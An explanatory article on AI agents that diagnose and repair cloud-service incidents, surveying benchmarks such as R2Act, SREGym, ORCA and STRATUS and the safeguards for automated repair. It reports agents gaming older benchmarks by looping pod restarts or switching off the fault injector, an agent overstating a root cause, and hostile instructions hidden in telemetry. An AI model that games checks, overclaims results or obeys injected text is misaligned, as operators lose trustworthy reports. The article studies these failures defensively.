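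According to Somarouthu, 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data, and its access to the company's cloud accounts is read-only. This makes it mostly an L2 system. It works from only an index of its 107 playbooks until an incident matches one. When a judgement is hard, the team's system queries models from three companies and gathers more evidence if they disagree.

Anthropic uses its own model, Claude, as the first responder when the pipeline that tests and releases its software breaks. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, engineer Sachin Malhotra describes a night when about 44 tests on a new service had stopped running. Claude traced the problem to a setting that somebody had switched on that morning and said the change was safe to reverse. A colleague reversed it, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal.

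For larger incidents, one agent directs several others, each searching a different source, such as logs, metrics or recent code changes. The first analysis arrives a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Malhotra does not report how often that analysis is right, and he says Claude sometimes needs correcting. After each incident, Claude adds what it learned to a file it reads at the start of the next one. One entry concerns a mistake by Malhotra, who drew a conclusion from a configuration file before checking the metrics.

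Alex Palcuie, who works on keeping Claude running, gave a more sceptical account in his talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* at the QCon London conference in March 2026. His best example dates from New Year's Eve, when errors began to appear on the service for Claude Opus 4.5. He asked Claude to investigate, though he doesn't say which version he used. Within seconds it had found a crash in the code that handles images. It then noticed that the failing requests each contained exactly 22 images and came from about 200 accounts, and that somebody had created some 4,000 similar accounts in the same period. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have reported a bug and gone no further.

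Palcuie's main example of Claude getting the cause wrong involves a cache. When Claude answers a question, it stores intermediate results for the text it has already read, so it doesn't have to reprocess all of it for every new word. If the servers lose this cache, they must reprocess a large number of prompts at once. On Palcuie's graphs, requests roughly double when the errors appear, and both later fall together. Each time he showed Claude such a graph, it concluded that demand had risen and that the company should add servers. He corrected it six or seven times. He could write the correction into its instructions, but he expects it to make the same kind of mistake in other situations.

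### Why correlated signals mislead

Claude had described the graph correctly. Requests and errors did rise together, but both rose because the cache had gone. Write $C$ for the loss of the cache, $R$ for a high number of requests and $E$ for errors. In the simplest case, where the extra requests do no harm of their own,

$$P(E \mid R) > P(E) \quad\text{but}\quad P(E \mid R, C) = P(E \mid C)$$

Errors may be more likely when there are many requests, but the number of requests may not help predict errors once we know the cache is lost. An engineer can check this by looking at busy periods when the cache was working. If errors were rare then, high demand alone is a poor explanation.

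In the real incident, the lost cache probably did cause a shortage of capacity, because reprocessing all those prompts overloaded the servers. New servers would have added capacity but left the cache broken. The retries in the payment incident produce the same pattern.

Misleading correlations are common in large services because the parts depend on one another. The typical errors of diagnostic agents listed in *STAR* (2026) include focusing on a part that was only affected by the failure, such as cart in the inventory incident, and settling on an explanation too early.

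The order of events should help identify the cause, but it can be hard to establish because clocks on different machines disagree slightly and many metrics are averages over a minute. At a company that releases software all day, several changes will fall just before any incident, so a recent change is not necessarily the cause. Palcuie finds it useful to ask Claude what changed, but says it tends to report finding the root cause when it has found three possible ones.

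Reversing one of the changes is a better test. If the errors stop soon afterwards, the evidence that the change caused them is much stronger, though the service might have recovered anyway. An agent with read-only access cannot run this experiment, so it has to find a comparison in existing data that distinguishes between the explanations, as the database agent did when it checked inventory's traffic.

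### Is missing telemetry the real problem?

Some engineers think the models already reason well enough and that the problem is the data. Chawla (2026), in *Your AI SRE needs better observability, not bigger models*, argues that companies typically keep detailed logs for only 7 to 14 days, so an agent cannot see a matching failure from six weeks ago. To save money, they also discard details such as user and request IDs, which an agent needs to work out whom a fault affects. Their databases are often too slow for an agent that may send 27 queries in one investigation.

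All of this is plausible, but ClickHouse published the article on its own site and recommends its own database as the solution. The article's main evidence also fits its claim poorly. ClickHouse's engineers gave leading models, including GPT-5, detailed telemetry, but the models still could not find root causes reliably. The engineers blamed "missing context, weak grounding, and no domain specialization", and only the first of these could mean missing telemetry.

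Other experiments show that reasoning matters a great deal when the telemetry stays the same. On RCAtlas, replacing Luna with Sol raised Codex's score from 68.9% to 87.0%. Sol examined fewer components than Luna and queried the faulty one in only a few more cases per hundred. Luna had often looked at the right component but drawn the wrong conclusion. Lu and colleagues also improved several agents by adding one check to tie the agent's claims to evidence and another to verify its diagnosis. Accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the agent, the model and the test set.

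But these tests can't show how often telemetry is missing in practice, because their designers tend to remove such cases. Bi and colleagues screened 542 incidents for RCAtlas and rejected 56, about one in ten, because neither a language model nor an automatic check could find any sign of the fault. Better reasoning would not have solved those incidents. The share is probably higher at an ordinary company, since the public datasets come from systems set up to be studied.

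Chawla is right about some services, but wrong to suggest that better data would be enough. Agents also lack knowledge of the particular system, and a larger database or a stronger model won't automatically supply it. Palcuie recognizes a lost cache because he has seen that outage many times, and the graph doesn't contain that experience.

Gopal and Krishnan measured how much lessons from past incidents help an agent diagnose new ones. They gave an agent incidents from one installation of OpenRCA's online marketplace, along with the correct answers, and it worked backwards to find the evidence for each answer. A second agent turned the results into rules about which signals point to which fault. When the researchers tried the rules on another installation of the same marketplace, the share of cases solved rose from 14.1% to 35.9% with the same model and telemetry. Rules that a model wrote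 from the names of the faults and metrics alone reached only 19.2%, so most of the gain came from experience with past incidents. However, the two installations were very similar, and a company would first need a collection of incidents with known causes.

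## Why does a correct diagnosis often lead to a wrong repair?

A correct diagnosis may not determine which operation to perform, exactly what to apply it to, or the new setting that is often needed. In a 2026 test on 302 incidents, the strongest language models nearly always named the faulty service, but even the best proposed an acceptable repair for only 60% of the incidents. Agents do considerably better when they can try a repair on a running system, look at the result and try again. Permanent code fixes are harder to judge, because a patch can remove the symptoms and still be wrong.

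### What counts as a valid repair

*Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2Act, a benchmark in which a system must choose a repair as well as find the cause. The researchers ran Online Boutique, a demonstration web shop, on Kubernetes and deliberately broke six of its services in eight ways. For each fault, they recorded logs, Kubernetes events and metrics before, during and after the failure. They kept the 302 incidents with complete records, which average nearly 42,000 log entries each.

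A repair plan in R2Act consists of an operation and a target service, plus any detail that the operation needs, such as a new memory limit. For each incident, the researchers defined the set of admissible operations and targets ($A$), the set of correct plans ($P^+$) and two incorrect ones ($P^-$) that represent common mistakes. A proposed plan $p$ is valid if

$$p \in P^+,\quad p \notin P^- \quad\text{and}\quad p \in A$$

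Recovery validity is the share of incidents for which a system's plan meets this test. A plan may match any entry in $P^+$, so a system can use any of several equivalent repairs, as long as the researchers included it.

The strongest systems were five language models with retrieval, in which a program looks up relevant material and adds it to the model's prompt. They identified the faulty service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents, but their recovery validity was only 36.8% to 60.3%.

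Some of those invalid repairs could have followed from a wrong diagnosis. Qi and colleagues therefore also looked only at incidents in which a model had identified both the service and the type of fault. If $C$ stands for a fully correct diagnosis and $V$ for a valid plan, the error rate that remains is

$$P(\text{not } V \mid C) = 1 - P(V \mid C)$$

The error rate ranged from 39.5% for the best of the five models, GLM, to 62.0% for the worst, MiniMax. Models without retrieval did worse, with error rates of 59.1% to 75.3%.

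### A restart that leaves the fault in place

In one of the incidents, the researchers made domain name system (DNS) lookups fail for the shop's cart service. Programs in a cluster find one another by name, and DNS translates each name into a network address. The cart program was still running, but it could not look up the addresses of the programs it depends on.

A model that outputs "cart service, DNS fault" has diagnosed this incident correctly. If it then recommends restarting cart, the usual first remedy for a failing service, Kubernetes stops the program and starts a new copy, which looks up the same names and gets the same errors. Restarts fix faults in a program's own memory, and this fault is outside it. The correct plan in R2Act is to repair name resolution for cart.

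The same problem arises with web routing faults, where restarting the service does not help and the right repair is usually to undo a traffic rule. The results for the five models with retrieval depend heavily on the type of fault.

| Fault | Repair that R2Act accepts | Incidents | Valid repairs, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU saturation | Run more copies of the service | 36 | 100% |
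| Pod failure | Restart the service | 36 | 92–100% |
| Network delay | Restart the service | 13 | 92–100% |
| HTTP abort (requests cut off) | Undo the configuration change | 39 | 33–100% |
| HTTP error (requests return errors) | Undo the configuration change | 48 | 15–75% |
| Memory pressure | Raise the memory limit | 34 | 29–65% |
| DNS fault (lookups fail) | Repair name resolution | 48 | 0% |
| DNS randomization (lookups return random addresses) | Repair name resolution | 48 | 0% |

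The models do well when the remedy is a restart or more copies of a service, routine repairs that Kubernetes controllers already make without a language model. All five models failed to repair any of the DNS incidents, although they named the right service in at least 88% of them.

The two DNS categories make up almost a third of the benchmark, so they strongly affect the overall figures. Without them, GLM's recovery validity would be about 88% and MiniMax's about 54%. For the best model, most of the gap comes from DNS faults. The weaker models also have trouble with configuration and memory faults.

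Qi and colleagues sorted the five models' 755 invalid plans by type of error. In 68% of them, the model chose the wrong operation. In another 30%, the operation was plausible but the plan was incomplete or badly formed, for instance because it omitted the dependency whose address cart could not find. Only ten plans had the right operation but the wrong target. An incomplete plan is less serious than a wrong one, since a stricter form might prevent it. But even if every incomplete plan had concerned DNS, about half of the DNS plans would still have named the wrong operation.

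### Does the diagnosis leave out something the repair needs?

Qi and colleagues tested how far a diagnosis determines the repair by writing a fixed rule with one operation for each type of fault. The rule prescribes a restart for pod failures and network delays, more copies for CPU saturation, a higher memory limit for memory pressure, a configuration rollback for HTTP faults, and a restart of the dependency for DNS faults. They gave the rule the true service and fault type for all 302 incidents, and it took details such as the route from each incident's list of admissible targets.

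The rule, a short list of instructions, produced a valid repair in 59.9% of cases. GLM, the best model, did about as well, with valid repairs for 60.5% of the incidents it had diagnosed correctly.

Qi and colleagues conclude that a repair requires more information than the faulty service and the fault type. An engineer who knows only that the catalogue service has an HTTP error doesn't know which rule to undo or how far the change should reach. That must be true of many real incidents, but the 59.9% score is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because some of the failures may come from the rule that chose the repairs. That rule restarts the dependency after a DNS fault, whereas R2Act's correct plan repairs name resolution. If all 96 DNS repairs failed for that reason, they account for most of the rule's roughly 121 failures, and a better instruction for DNS might have raised the score considerably.

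The study's comparison of GLM with and without retrieval gives clearer evidence that the models lacked knowledge about repairs. Without retrieval, GLM named the right service in 99.7% of incidents and proposed a valid repair in 31.5%. With retrieval, it named the right service just as often but proposed a valid repair in 60.3%. The retrieved material must therefore have helped GLM choose the operation or complete the plan.

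More telemetry did not have the same effect. GLM's recovery validity stayed at 61.9% when it was given events and metrics in addition to logs. (These figures are averages over five parts of the data, so they differ slightly from the overall score.) Qwen, a weaker model on this test, improved from 32.1% to 48.0%. Telemetry can show what is wrong with cart's name lookups, but it rarely records which operations the company allows or what each one would change.

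### How far the R2Act result reaches

R2Act covers one demonstration application with few services. Valid repairs could be harder to find in a bank's payment system, which has more dependencies and its own rules about who may change what. But the bank's engineers would also write down the correct repairs for common faults, which could make those repairs easier to find.

The results also depend on which models were tested. The five models with retrieval (Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax, DeepSeek and GLM) came from Chinese developers, and Qi and colleagues did not test any from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Each model also had to commit to a plan without seeing how the plan affected the system.

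Qi and colleagues did run the plans of one model, Qwen, on a live cluster. They injected each of the 302 faults again, carried out Qwen's plan and checked the shop's health within 75 seconds. All 146 plans that had passed the written test restored the service, which is good evidence that the accepted repairs work. However, the researchers counted a recovery only if the plan had passed that test, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the other 156 plans would also have worked. Recovery validity may therefore understate how often a model's repair would help.

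The R2Act researchers created faults with Chaos Mesh, a tool that disturbs a running system by stopping pods, delaying traffic or using up processor time. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) object in *SREGym* that such tools inject symptoms instead of defects, so the only real cure is to switch the tool off. They direct this at other benchmarks, but it also applies to R2Act. When Chaos Mesh slows the network, there is no faulty cable or bad setting for a model to find and fix.

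### MicroRemed: repairing with the diagnosis supplied

An earlier benchmark, *MicroRemed* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), tests only repair. It gives the model the name of the failed service and the type of failure, which is one of seven. The model must then write a repair script for Ansible, a tool that applies changes to servers. A program runs the script on a live system and checks whether the fault has gone.

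Zhang and colleagues tested nine models from 2025 on three applications. The best, Qwen3-Plus, repaired 30.3% of the failures when it had to write the repair script in one go. Its score rose to 38.9% when it could first query the running system and then revise the script once if the repair failed. Removing the chance to revise lowered scores by 7.2 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for removing the queries. Queries sometimes made the scripts worse, apparently because the extra information distracted the model.

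Knowing which service has a fault, and what the fault is, may not be enough to repair it. In one case, Zhang and colleagues overloaded the processor of a news service in a train-booking application. A language model, which their account of the case does not name, checked the service's settings, found one copy running, and wrote a script to run three. The script worked, but the fault remained because the overload affected one particular pod, and adding copies did nothing for it. On its second attempt, the model doubled the service's processor limit and restarted the service, and the check passed.

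The first script would have passed the R2Act benchmark, where running more copies is the correct repair for CPU saturation. R2Act's live test measures the health of the system, which extra copies can restore by sharing the load, while MicroRemed measures the processor use of the service where the fault was injected. Three copies might satisfy an engineer who wanted customers to stop seeing errors, but not one who wanted the overloaded pod back to normal. Zhao and colleagues make the related point that an action in Kubernetes has to reach the right level, because a service, a pod and the node beneath it are separate.

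Zhang and colleagues credit the higher processor limit with finally fixing the fault, but the second script also replaced the pod, and that alone may have been enough to escape an overload aimed at the old one.

MicroRemed's low scores fit R2Act's finding that models struggle with repairs even when they have the correct diagnosis. But some of the difficulty probably comes from MicroRemed's set-up, because its prompt tells models to keep services running and not to treat restarts as a primary strategy. In the one-attempt version, the models almost never repaired a failed pod, whereas the models in R2Act, which could recommend a restart, nearly always chose the right remedy.

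### Agents that can try again

SREGym, a benchmark by Clark and colleagues, gives an agent a live Kubernetes system with a fault in it. The agent investigates with ordinary engineering tools, submits a diagnosis, and then can make any changes until it judges the failure mitigated. A program checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy. Each agent attempted each of the 90 problems three times.

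Two of the agents, Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, are general coding agents. Stratus, built partly by the same researchers, is a specialized agent that can undo a failed repair and try another. The results below are for runs without unrelated background disturbances.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Failure mitigated | Mitigated after a correct diagnosis | Mitigated after a wrong diagnosis |
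|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 89.2% | 61.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 83.6% | 54.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 76.2% | 34.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 67.9% | 21.7% |

The gap between diagnosis and repair still exists, but it is much smaller than in R2Act. The agents failed to mitigate 11% to 32% of the failures they diagnosed correctly. Claude Code and Stratus with Sonnet each repaired more failures than they diagnosed correctly.

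The agents could do this because they saw the effects of their repairs. When a failure persisted, an agent could conclude that its diagnosis was wrong and form another. Stratus with Sonnet averaged 3.82 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. In other cases, the agent recognized a familiar symptom and applied the usual remedy without understanding the cause. Under R2Act, only these agents' first plans would have counted. On a real service, though, every failed attempt makes another change to a system that is already failing.

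Some of the diagnoses marked wrong were probably partly right. A language model grades each diagnosis on nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault is, what it is and how far its effects reach, and a diagnosis must satisfy at least seven to pass. An agent could therefore find the faulty component and still fail because it blamed too many others. Finding that component may have been enough to guide the repair.

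Stronger models seem to account for some of the improvement too. With the same Stratus agent, changing the model from Kimi K2.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised mitigation after a correct diagnosis from 67.9% to 89.2%. The agents also did better than earlier ones on older problems. SREGym includes 34 problems from ITBench and AIOpsLab, an older benchmark that scores detection, localization, diagnosis and mitigation separately. On these problems, Stratus with Sonnet mitigated 83.3% of the failures, Claude Code 71.6%, Codex 66.7% and Stratus with Kimi 46.1%. In 2025, agents had resolved only 11.4% of ITBench's reliability scenarios. The problems and the scoring have changed since then, so these figures show progress but cannot measure it exactly.

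A high mitigation score is also too easy to get on the older benchmarks. According to Clark and colleagues, a simple loop that keeps restarting pods can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 mitigation problems, because it clears the alert without removing the defect. In ITBench and AIOpsLab, an agent can also find the program that injects the fault and turn it off. SREGym hides that program from agents and checks the state of the live system instead of the alerts.

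The gap between mitigation and diagnosis reappears on 13 new problems with harder faults. Claude Code mitigated 74.4% of these but diagnosed only 38.5% correctly. Codex fell to 41.0% for mitigation and 25.6% for diagnosis. In one problem, a damaged disk sector causes some data reads to fail. Stratus and Claude Code each tried it three times and blamed the application's error handling in every run. Neither proposed checking the disk. A developer who acted on that diagnosis would rewrite working code and leave the damaged disk in service.

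Another group of problems has two interacting causes. In one problem, a hotel-booking application gives up on each call after 50 milliseconds and may retry it 30 times. A short burst of processor load makes the calls time out, and the retries then keep the system overloaded after the burst ends. The agents generally noticed either the retry settings or the shortage of processing capacity, but none identified both. Adding capacity without changing the retry settings may end the incident, but the next burst can cause another.

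When Clark and colleagues added unrelated, short-lived faults, every agent diagnosed fewer failures correctly. Stratus with Sonnet also mitigated fewer (61.1%, down from 78.5%), but Claude Code's mitigation score barely changed. The agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly, and some ignored evidence of the real cause because it did not fit the unrelated fault they were investigating.

### Permanent fixes in code

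Most of these repairs restore service without changing the program. If the fault is in the code, as with the payment service's unbounded cache, somebody still has to write a patch.

Machines have made good progress in patching security flaws. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams built systems to find and patch flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. At the final in August 2025, DARPA announced that the seven finalists' systems had together found 54 of the flaws that the organizers had planted and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. Patching again lagged behind finding, but by much less than in R2Act.

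Security flaws suit this kind of automation because a system can often prove that a flaw exists by constructing an input that triggers it, such as one that crashes the program. After patching the program, the system can rerun that input to check whether the crash is gone, and run the program's other tests to check whether the patch broke anything. An engineer handling an incident usually has no such input, only telemetry from the service that malfunctioned.

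Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ORCA*, tried to produce patches from that telemetry. Their system, also called ORCA, compares records from the failed run with records from a healthy run under the same load. It scores each method (a named section of the code) by how strongly the evidence of failure points to it:

$$s = \frac{e_f}{\sqrt{(e_f+n_f)(e_f+e_p)}}$$

Here $e_f$ is the evidence from the failed run that points to the method, $n_f$ is the evidence from that run that points elsewhere, and $e_p$ is the evidence from the healthy run that points to the method. Suppose 8 of 10 abnormal log messages come from one method, which also produced 2 such messages in the healthy run. Its score is $8/\sqrt{10 \times 10}$, or 0.8. ORCA averages the scores from logs, traces and metrics and passes the highest-scoring methods to a language model, which writes the patch. A separate search handles configuration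 files. If neither approach produces a usable patch, an agent explores the whole code base.

ORCA then checks whether each patch applies to the code, whether it is correct (where the benchmark provides a way to test this), and whether it passes only because it weakened a test. Finally, ORCA deploys the patched program, repeats the same traffic, and checks whether the signs of failure have diminished.

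The last check, the replay, can be misleading. Gao and colleagues planted 100 faults in the Python code of Online Boutique. ORCA produced 95 patches that reduced the signs of failure, but only 58 that made the altered code match the original again. At least 37 patches therefore reduced the symptoms without restoring the code. A few of those may also be correct, since a fault can have more than one good fix, but passing the replay did not guarantee a correct repair.

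The numbers are even lower for real incidents. Gao and colleagues reproduced 56 incidents from four open-source projects and created 94 variants of some of them.

| Outcome for the 150 real-incident cases | ORCA | mini-SWE-agent, a general coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Patch changes a file that the developers changed | 49 | 58 |
| Patch applies to the code | 113 | 74 |
| Signs of failure decrease in the replay | 45 | 23 |
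| Signs of failure fall by more than 90% | 16 | 7 |

The general agent used about 25 times as much text per case as ORCA and found the right file more often, but its patches reduced the signs of failure only about half as often. Repair takes more than finding the right place in the code, just as it took more than naming the right service in R2Act.

Gao and colleagues read the 45 ORCA patches that had reduced the signs of failure and confirmed that 31 of them, about a fifth of all 150 cases, addressed the fault. The other 14 made the telemetry look better, but the researchers could not confirm them as repairs. Of the 31 confirmed repairs, 20 changed a different file from the one the original developers had changed, so a test that only compared files would have rejected most of them.

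The replay can also miss slow faults, because each recording in the benchmark covers only five minutes. If the payment service's cache takes six hours to fill the memory, a patch that merely slows the leak or gives the program more memory would appear to work in a five-minute replay. To catch the problem, a developer would have to run a longer test or read the code and see that the cache still has no limit.

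Some faults barely appear in telemetry. Gao and colleagues planted another 100 faults in the Java code of a train-booking application, many of which made methods return wrong values without causing errors or delays. ORCA changed the right file in 94 cases, but only 32 patches both applied and compiled, and 30 of those passed the tests written to expose the fault. In many of the failures, the model found the fault but could not produce a patch that worked with the surrounding code.

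### Repairing the agents themselves

A language-model agent is software too, so it can have bugs of its own. *SelfHeal* (Islam, Raza and Wardat, 2026) examines 930 bugs that developers had reported or fixed in such agents. Developers often fixed them by adding a missing step, changing a setting or adapting to a new version of a library. Rewriting the instructions to the model accounted for only 5% to 7% of the fixes.

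The hardest bugs cause a wrong answer without an error message. One developer's agent could not answer "What's my name?" even though the user had already told it. The agent still had the name in memory, since it answered correctly when the user asked "Do you know my name?" The fault lay in how the model interpreted the first question, so repairing the memory code, the most obvious fix, would not have solved the problem.

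Islam and colleagues collected 37 bugs that produce wrong output and built a system, SelfHeal, to repair them. One agent writes a fix, using web searches and rules drawn from earlier repairs. A second agent compares the fix with the original code and either accepts it or sends it back with reasons, for up to three rounds. SelfHeal repaired 22 of the 37 bugs with Gemini 3 Pro, 21 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 20 with GPT-5.2. These differences are too small to rank the models. The repair rules seem to matter more. The Gemini version repaired seven fewer bugs without them, and five fewer without web search. This is consistent with R2Act, where retrieval improved GLM's repairs but not its diagnoses.

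Despite its name, SelfHeal does not meet the definition of a self-healing system, because it doesn't monitor a running agent or detect when something goes wrong. A person has to supply the faulty program and a sentence explaining what it should do. The reviewing agent also receives the test file for each bug, which the researchers wrote from a known solution. A developer with a misbehaving agent in production would seldom have such a file.

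## What would infrastructure need before machines could repair it safely?

Before machines could repair infrastructure safely, engineers would have to build eight things: adequate telemetry, a current map of dependencies and recent changes, separate permissions for reading and writing, a fixed set of well-defined actions, checks just before each action, trials on a small share of traffic, verification against what users experience, and a way to undo a repair. Many companies already have some of these for their human engineers, but a machine needs stricter versions because it may act within seconds, before anyone has looked.

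Agents still make mistakes after long use in production. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, covers DualLane, a system whose operator reported 7.1% agent-induced errors after more than a year of use. Better models may lower that figure, but a payment service still needs protection from the remaining errors.

Suppose that release 42 of the payment service introduced the unbounded cache. A repair system with L4 authority has found the cause and selected a rollback to release 41.

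### Telemetry and a current map

The system can choose that repair only if its telemetry rules out the other explanations. It needs memory use for each release, response times and a count of distinct orders. Otherwise it may repair the wrong fault. It also has to detect missing data. If the program that collects payment errors crashes, the error graph may drop to zero, which looks like a recovery. All this is expensive because the company has to store and search telemetry all year for a few incidents, and developers have to add the measurements to every service. Telemetry can also contain hostile instructions, for example in text that an outsider typed into a form, so an agent must treat all of it as untrusted.

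A map of dependencies and recent changes helps prevent a repair to one service from breaking another. For example, the checkout team may have released a new version an hour after release 42 that sends a field only release 42 understands. Going back to release 41 would then stop the memory leak but make every checkout fail. Zhao and colleagues call for a versioned resource model, a record that links each business function to its services, versions, machines, network routes, owners and performance targets. Most of the work is keeping the record current, because every tool that changes the system must also update it.

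Some companies buy the map instead. Eshun and colleagues compared eight commercial products and found that the most autonomous ones came from vendors that already controlled the surrounding systems. Databricks, for instance, runs the computing, the data catalogue and the scheduler, so its agents can trace a failure through all three, but only for work that runs on Databricks. Eshun and colleagues also propose an open-source design that two to four engineers could build in stages, but they have not measured how well it works.

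### Permissions and the action envelope

The agent that investigates a problem should not hold the credentials needed to change the system. Then, if it is confused or manipulated, it can recommend a bad change but cannot make it. Some tools make this separation awkward. For example, a service mesh, the software layer that routes requests between services, uses the same interface to show where traffic goes and to redirect it. Engineers have to wrap such tools so that viewing and changing the system require separate credentials.

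The repairing agent then needs typed actions, which are more limited than a command line. A typed action is a form with named fields, such as "return *service* from *this release* to *that release*", that ordinary software can check before the action runs. For the payment service, the envelope might allow this action only if the older release ran in production within the past week, and only for one service at a time. Microsoft's engineers similarly capped how many nodes Narya could treat at once.

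Typed actions would catch many of the incomplete plans that Qi and colleagues found in R2Act, such as a DNS repair that omits the dependency. They would miss most of the others, in which the model chose the wrong operation, because a restart can be valid in form and still be useless. In those cases, the envelope limits the damage. Engineers have to write and test every action in the envelope, and any incident that needs a different action goes to a person.

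### Checks before and during the repair

Several minutes may pass between the diagnosis and the repair, and an engineer may have rolled back the payment service by then. So immediately before acting, the system checks that release 42 is still running, release 41 is still available, no other deployment is in progress, and the database still has the format that release 41 expects. Kubernetes offers a dry run, which tests a command without applying it. That would catch a misspelled service name, but not a database that release 41 can no longer read. Somebody has to write the database check, and similar checks for every other action.

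The next safeguard is a trial, often called a canary, in which the repair reaches only a small share of traffic, so a bad repair cannot harm everyone at once. New copies of the payment service start with empty memory, so they will look healthier than the old ones whichever release they run. A fair trial therefore compares fresh copies of release 41 with fresh copies of release 42, and even then the difference may take hours to appear.

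Trials also cost time while customers are still suffering. Suppose the shop takes 1,000 payments a minute and sends 50 of them to release 41. If release 41 has a fault of its own that makes a share $p$ of payments fail, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ payments is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a fault affects 2% of payments, the chance that a trial misses it falls below 5% after 149 payments, or about three minutes. If it affects 0.2%, that takes 1,497 payments, or half an hour. A small shop with fewer payments would wait much longer. Some repairs can't be trialled at all, such as switching over a master database, which can't be done for only 5% of its users.

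### Verification and undo

Verification keeps the system from closing an incident before it is over. For payments, the best measures are the share of customers who complete a purchase, how long they take, and the size of the queue of delayed payments. Response codes alone would miss a release that charges the wrong amount. To catch that, the company has to build checks specific to its business that run test purchases or compare charges with orders.

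If the repair makes matters worse, the system has to undo it, in this case by restoring release 42. That is easy if the system saved the old configuration and nothing else has changed. Being able to undo repairs also makes mistakes less harmful, so the system can try several repairs. Stratus, the agent with the highest mitigation score in SREGym, relies on this ability.

### How Stratus limits the damage

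*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among four agents. A detection agent detects the failure and a diagnosis agent looks for its cause. Both have read-only access. A mitigation agent plans and carries out repairs, and an undo agent reverses repairs that fail. Fixed program logic, rather than a language model, determines which agent runs next.

Their safety rule is called Transactional No-Regression. It needs a number for how bad the state of the system is, so they define the severity of a state $s$ as

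$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|$$

where $|A|$ is the number of active alerts, $|V|$ the number of broken service-level agreements and $|L|$ the number of unhealthy nodes. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are positive. A total crash has infinite severity.

The mitigation agent works in transactions of at most $K$ commands. It records the state before the first command, $s_{pre}$, runs the commands and examines the resulting state, $s_{post}$. It keeps the repair if

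$$s_{post} \text{ is not a crash} \quad\text{and}\quad \mu(s_{post}) \le \mu(s_{pre})$$

Otherwise the undo agent restores $s_{pre}$. If the severity was $b$ when Stratus detected the failure, then every state $s$ between transactions satisfies

$$\mu(s) \le b$$

The proof is by induction. The claim holds at the start. A reading agent changes nothing, a successful transaction leaves the severity the same or lower, and a failed one restores the state it began from, so no step can raise the severity above $b$.

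In one of the paper's examples, a repair installs a bad program image. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, when Stratus undoes the repair and severity returns to 15. This satisfies the rule, which compares severity only before and after a transaction, even though customers were using the service when severity was 30. The rule also accepts equal severity, so it allows a repair that achieves nothing.

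The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

1. Only one agent at a time can change the system.
2. Undo is faithful, meaning that it restores the earlier state exactly.
3. The risk is bounded, because no transaction exceeds $K$ commands. Chen and colleagues set $K$ to 20.

To undo changes faithfully, Stratus records each one on a stack with the previous state of whatever it changed, then reverses them from last to first. It rejects commands it cannot reverse, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

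### Did undo help?

With GPT-4o, Stratus solved 9 of the 13 mitigation problems in AIOpsLab (69.2%), compared with 46.2% for the next best agent. On ITBench it solved 9 of 18 (50%), while the benchmark's own agent scored 9.2%. The ITBench result is much less impressive than it looks, because in eight problems Stratus succeeded by restarting pods one at a time, a shortcut that Clark and colleagues later pointed out in that benchmark.

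The best evidence for undo comes from an experiment that reran the AIOpsLab problems with parts of Stratus removed. With a single attempt, Stratus solved two of the 13 problems. When it could retry but not undo, each new attempt started from the mess the last one had left, and it solved three. When it could do both, it solved nine. Thirteen problems is a small set, but the difference is large and the explanation is plausible.

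Safe retries are slow. Stratus averaged 13.5 minutes per problem, against less than four for the next best agent, and it retried at least five times in more than 30% of the problems. These delays occurred in a benchmark, but in a real outage they could keep customers waiting to pay.

### When the assumptions fail

The first assumption covers only Stratus's own agents, but on a real service, on-call engineers, deployment tools and Kubernetes controllers also make changes. Suppose Stratus records the state of the payment service and begins its repair, and an engineer then raises the service's memory limit to keep it running. If the repair fails, restoring the recorded state may erase the engineer's change. Stratus may also keep a harmful repair if another team fixes an unrelated fault at the same moment, because the other fix lowers total severity. Chen and colleagues say their method cannot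 handle several writers at once. A company would have to make every person and tool respect the same lock, or make the undo agent stop whenever something has changed since the recording.

Faithful undo is harder still. If a repair deletes customer records that have no backup, they can't be recovered. Restoring a database from a copy made ten minutes ago recovers the old records but loses every order placed since. The severity score may not even reflect the damage. If a repair deletes the queue of delayed payments, the queue's alert clears, the score improves, and the repair stays in place.

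A payment that has already gone out can't be undone either. The company can send a refund, but the customer may have gone overdrawn in the meantime. It can also be hard to tell whether the payment went through. If a server carries out a request but its confirmation gets lost, an agent that sees only a timeout may try again and charge the customer twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem on 12 simulated business tasks, such as renewing a subscription. When the agents simply retried, Gemini 3.8 Flash caused duplicate effects in 65.6% of trials and GLM-5.2 in 51.3%.

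The known remedy is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when the agent repeats a request. A server that has seen the label before returns the earlier result instead of acting again. The key works only if the server supports it, and only three of the 12 servers did at first. When Sah and colleagues added support to all of them, the two models recovered in 97.2% of the trials they could complete when there was no fault, up from 33.2%, and caused no duplicates. So the payment provider has to build the protection into its server, which the shop may not control.

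An agent can also look before it repeats a request. For four of the tasks, Sah and colleagues interrupted the change at three different moments:

| What the agent does after the error | Recovered: fault before the change | Fault halfway through | Fault after the change, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Retries with an idempotency key where supported | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
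| Checks the current state, then retries if needed | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

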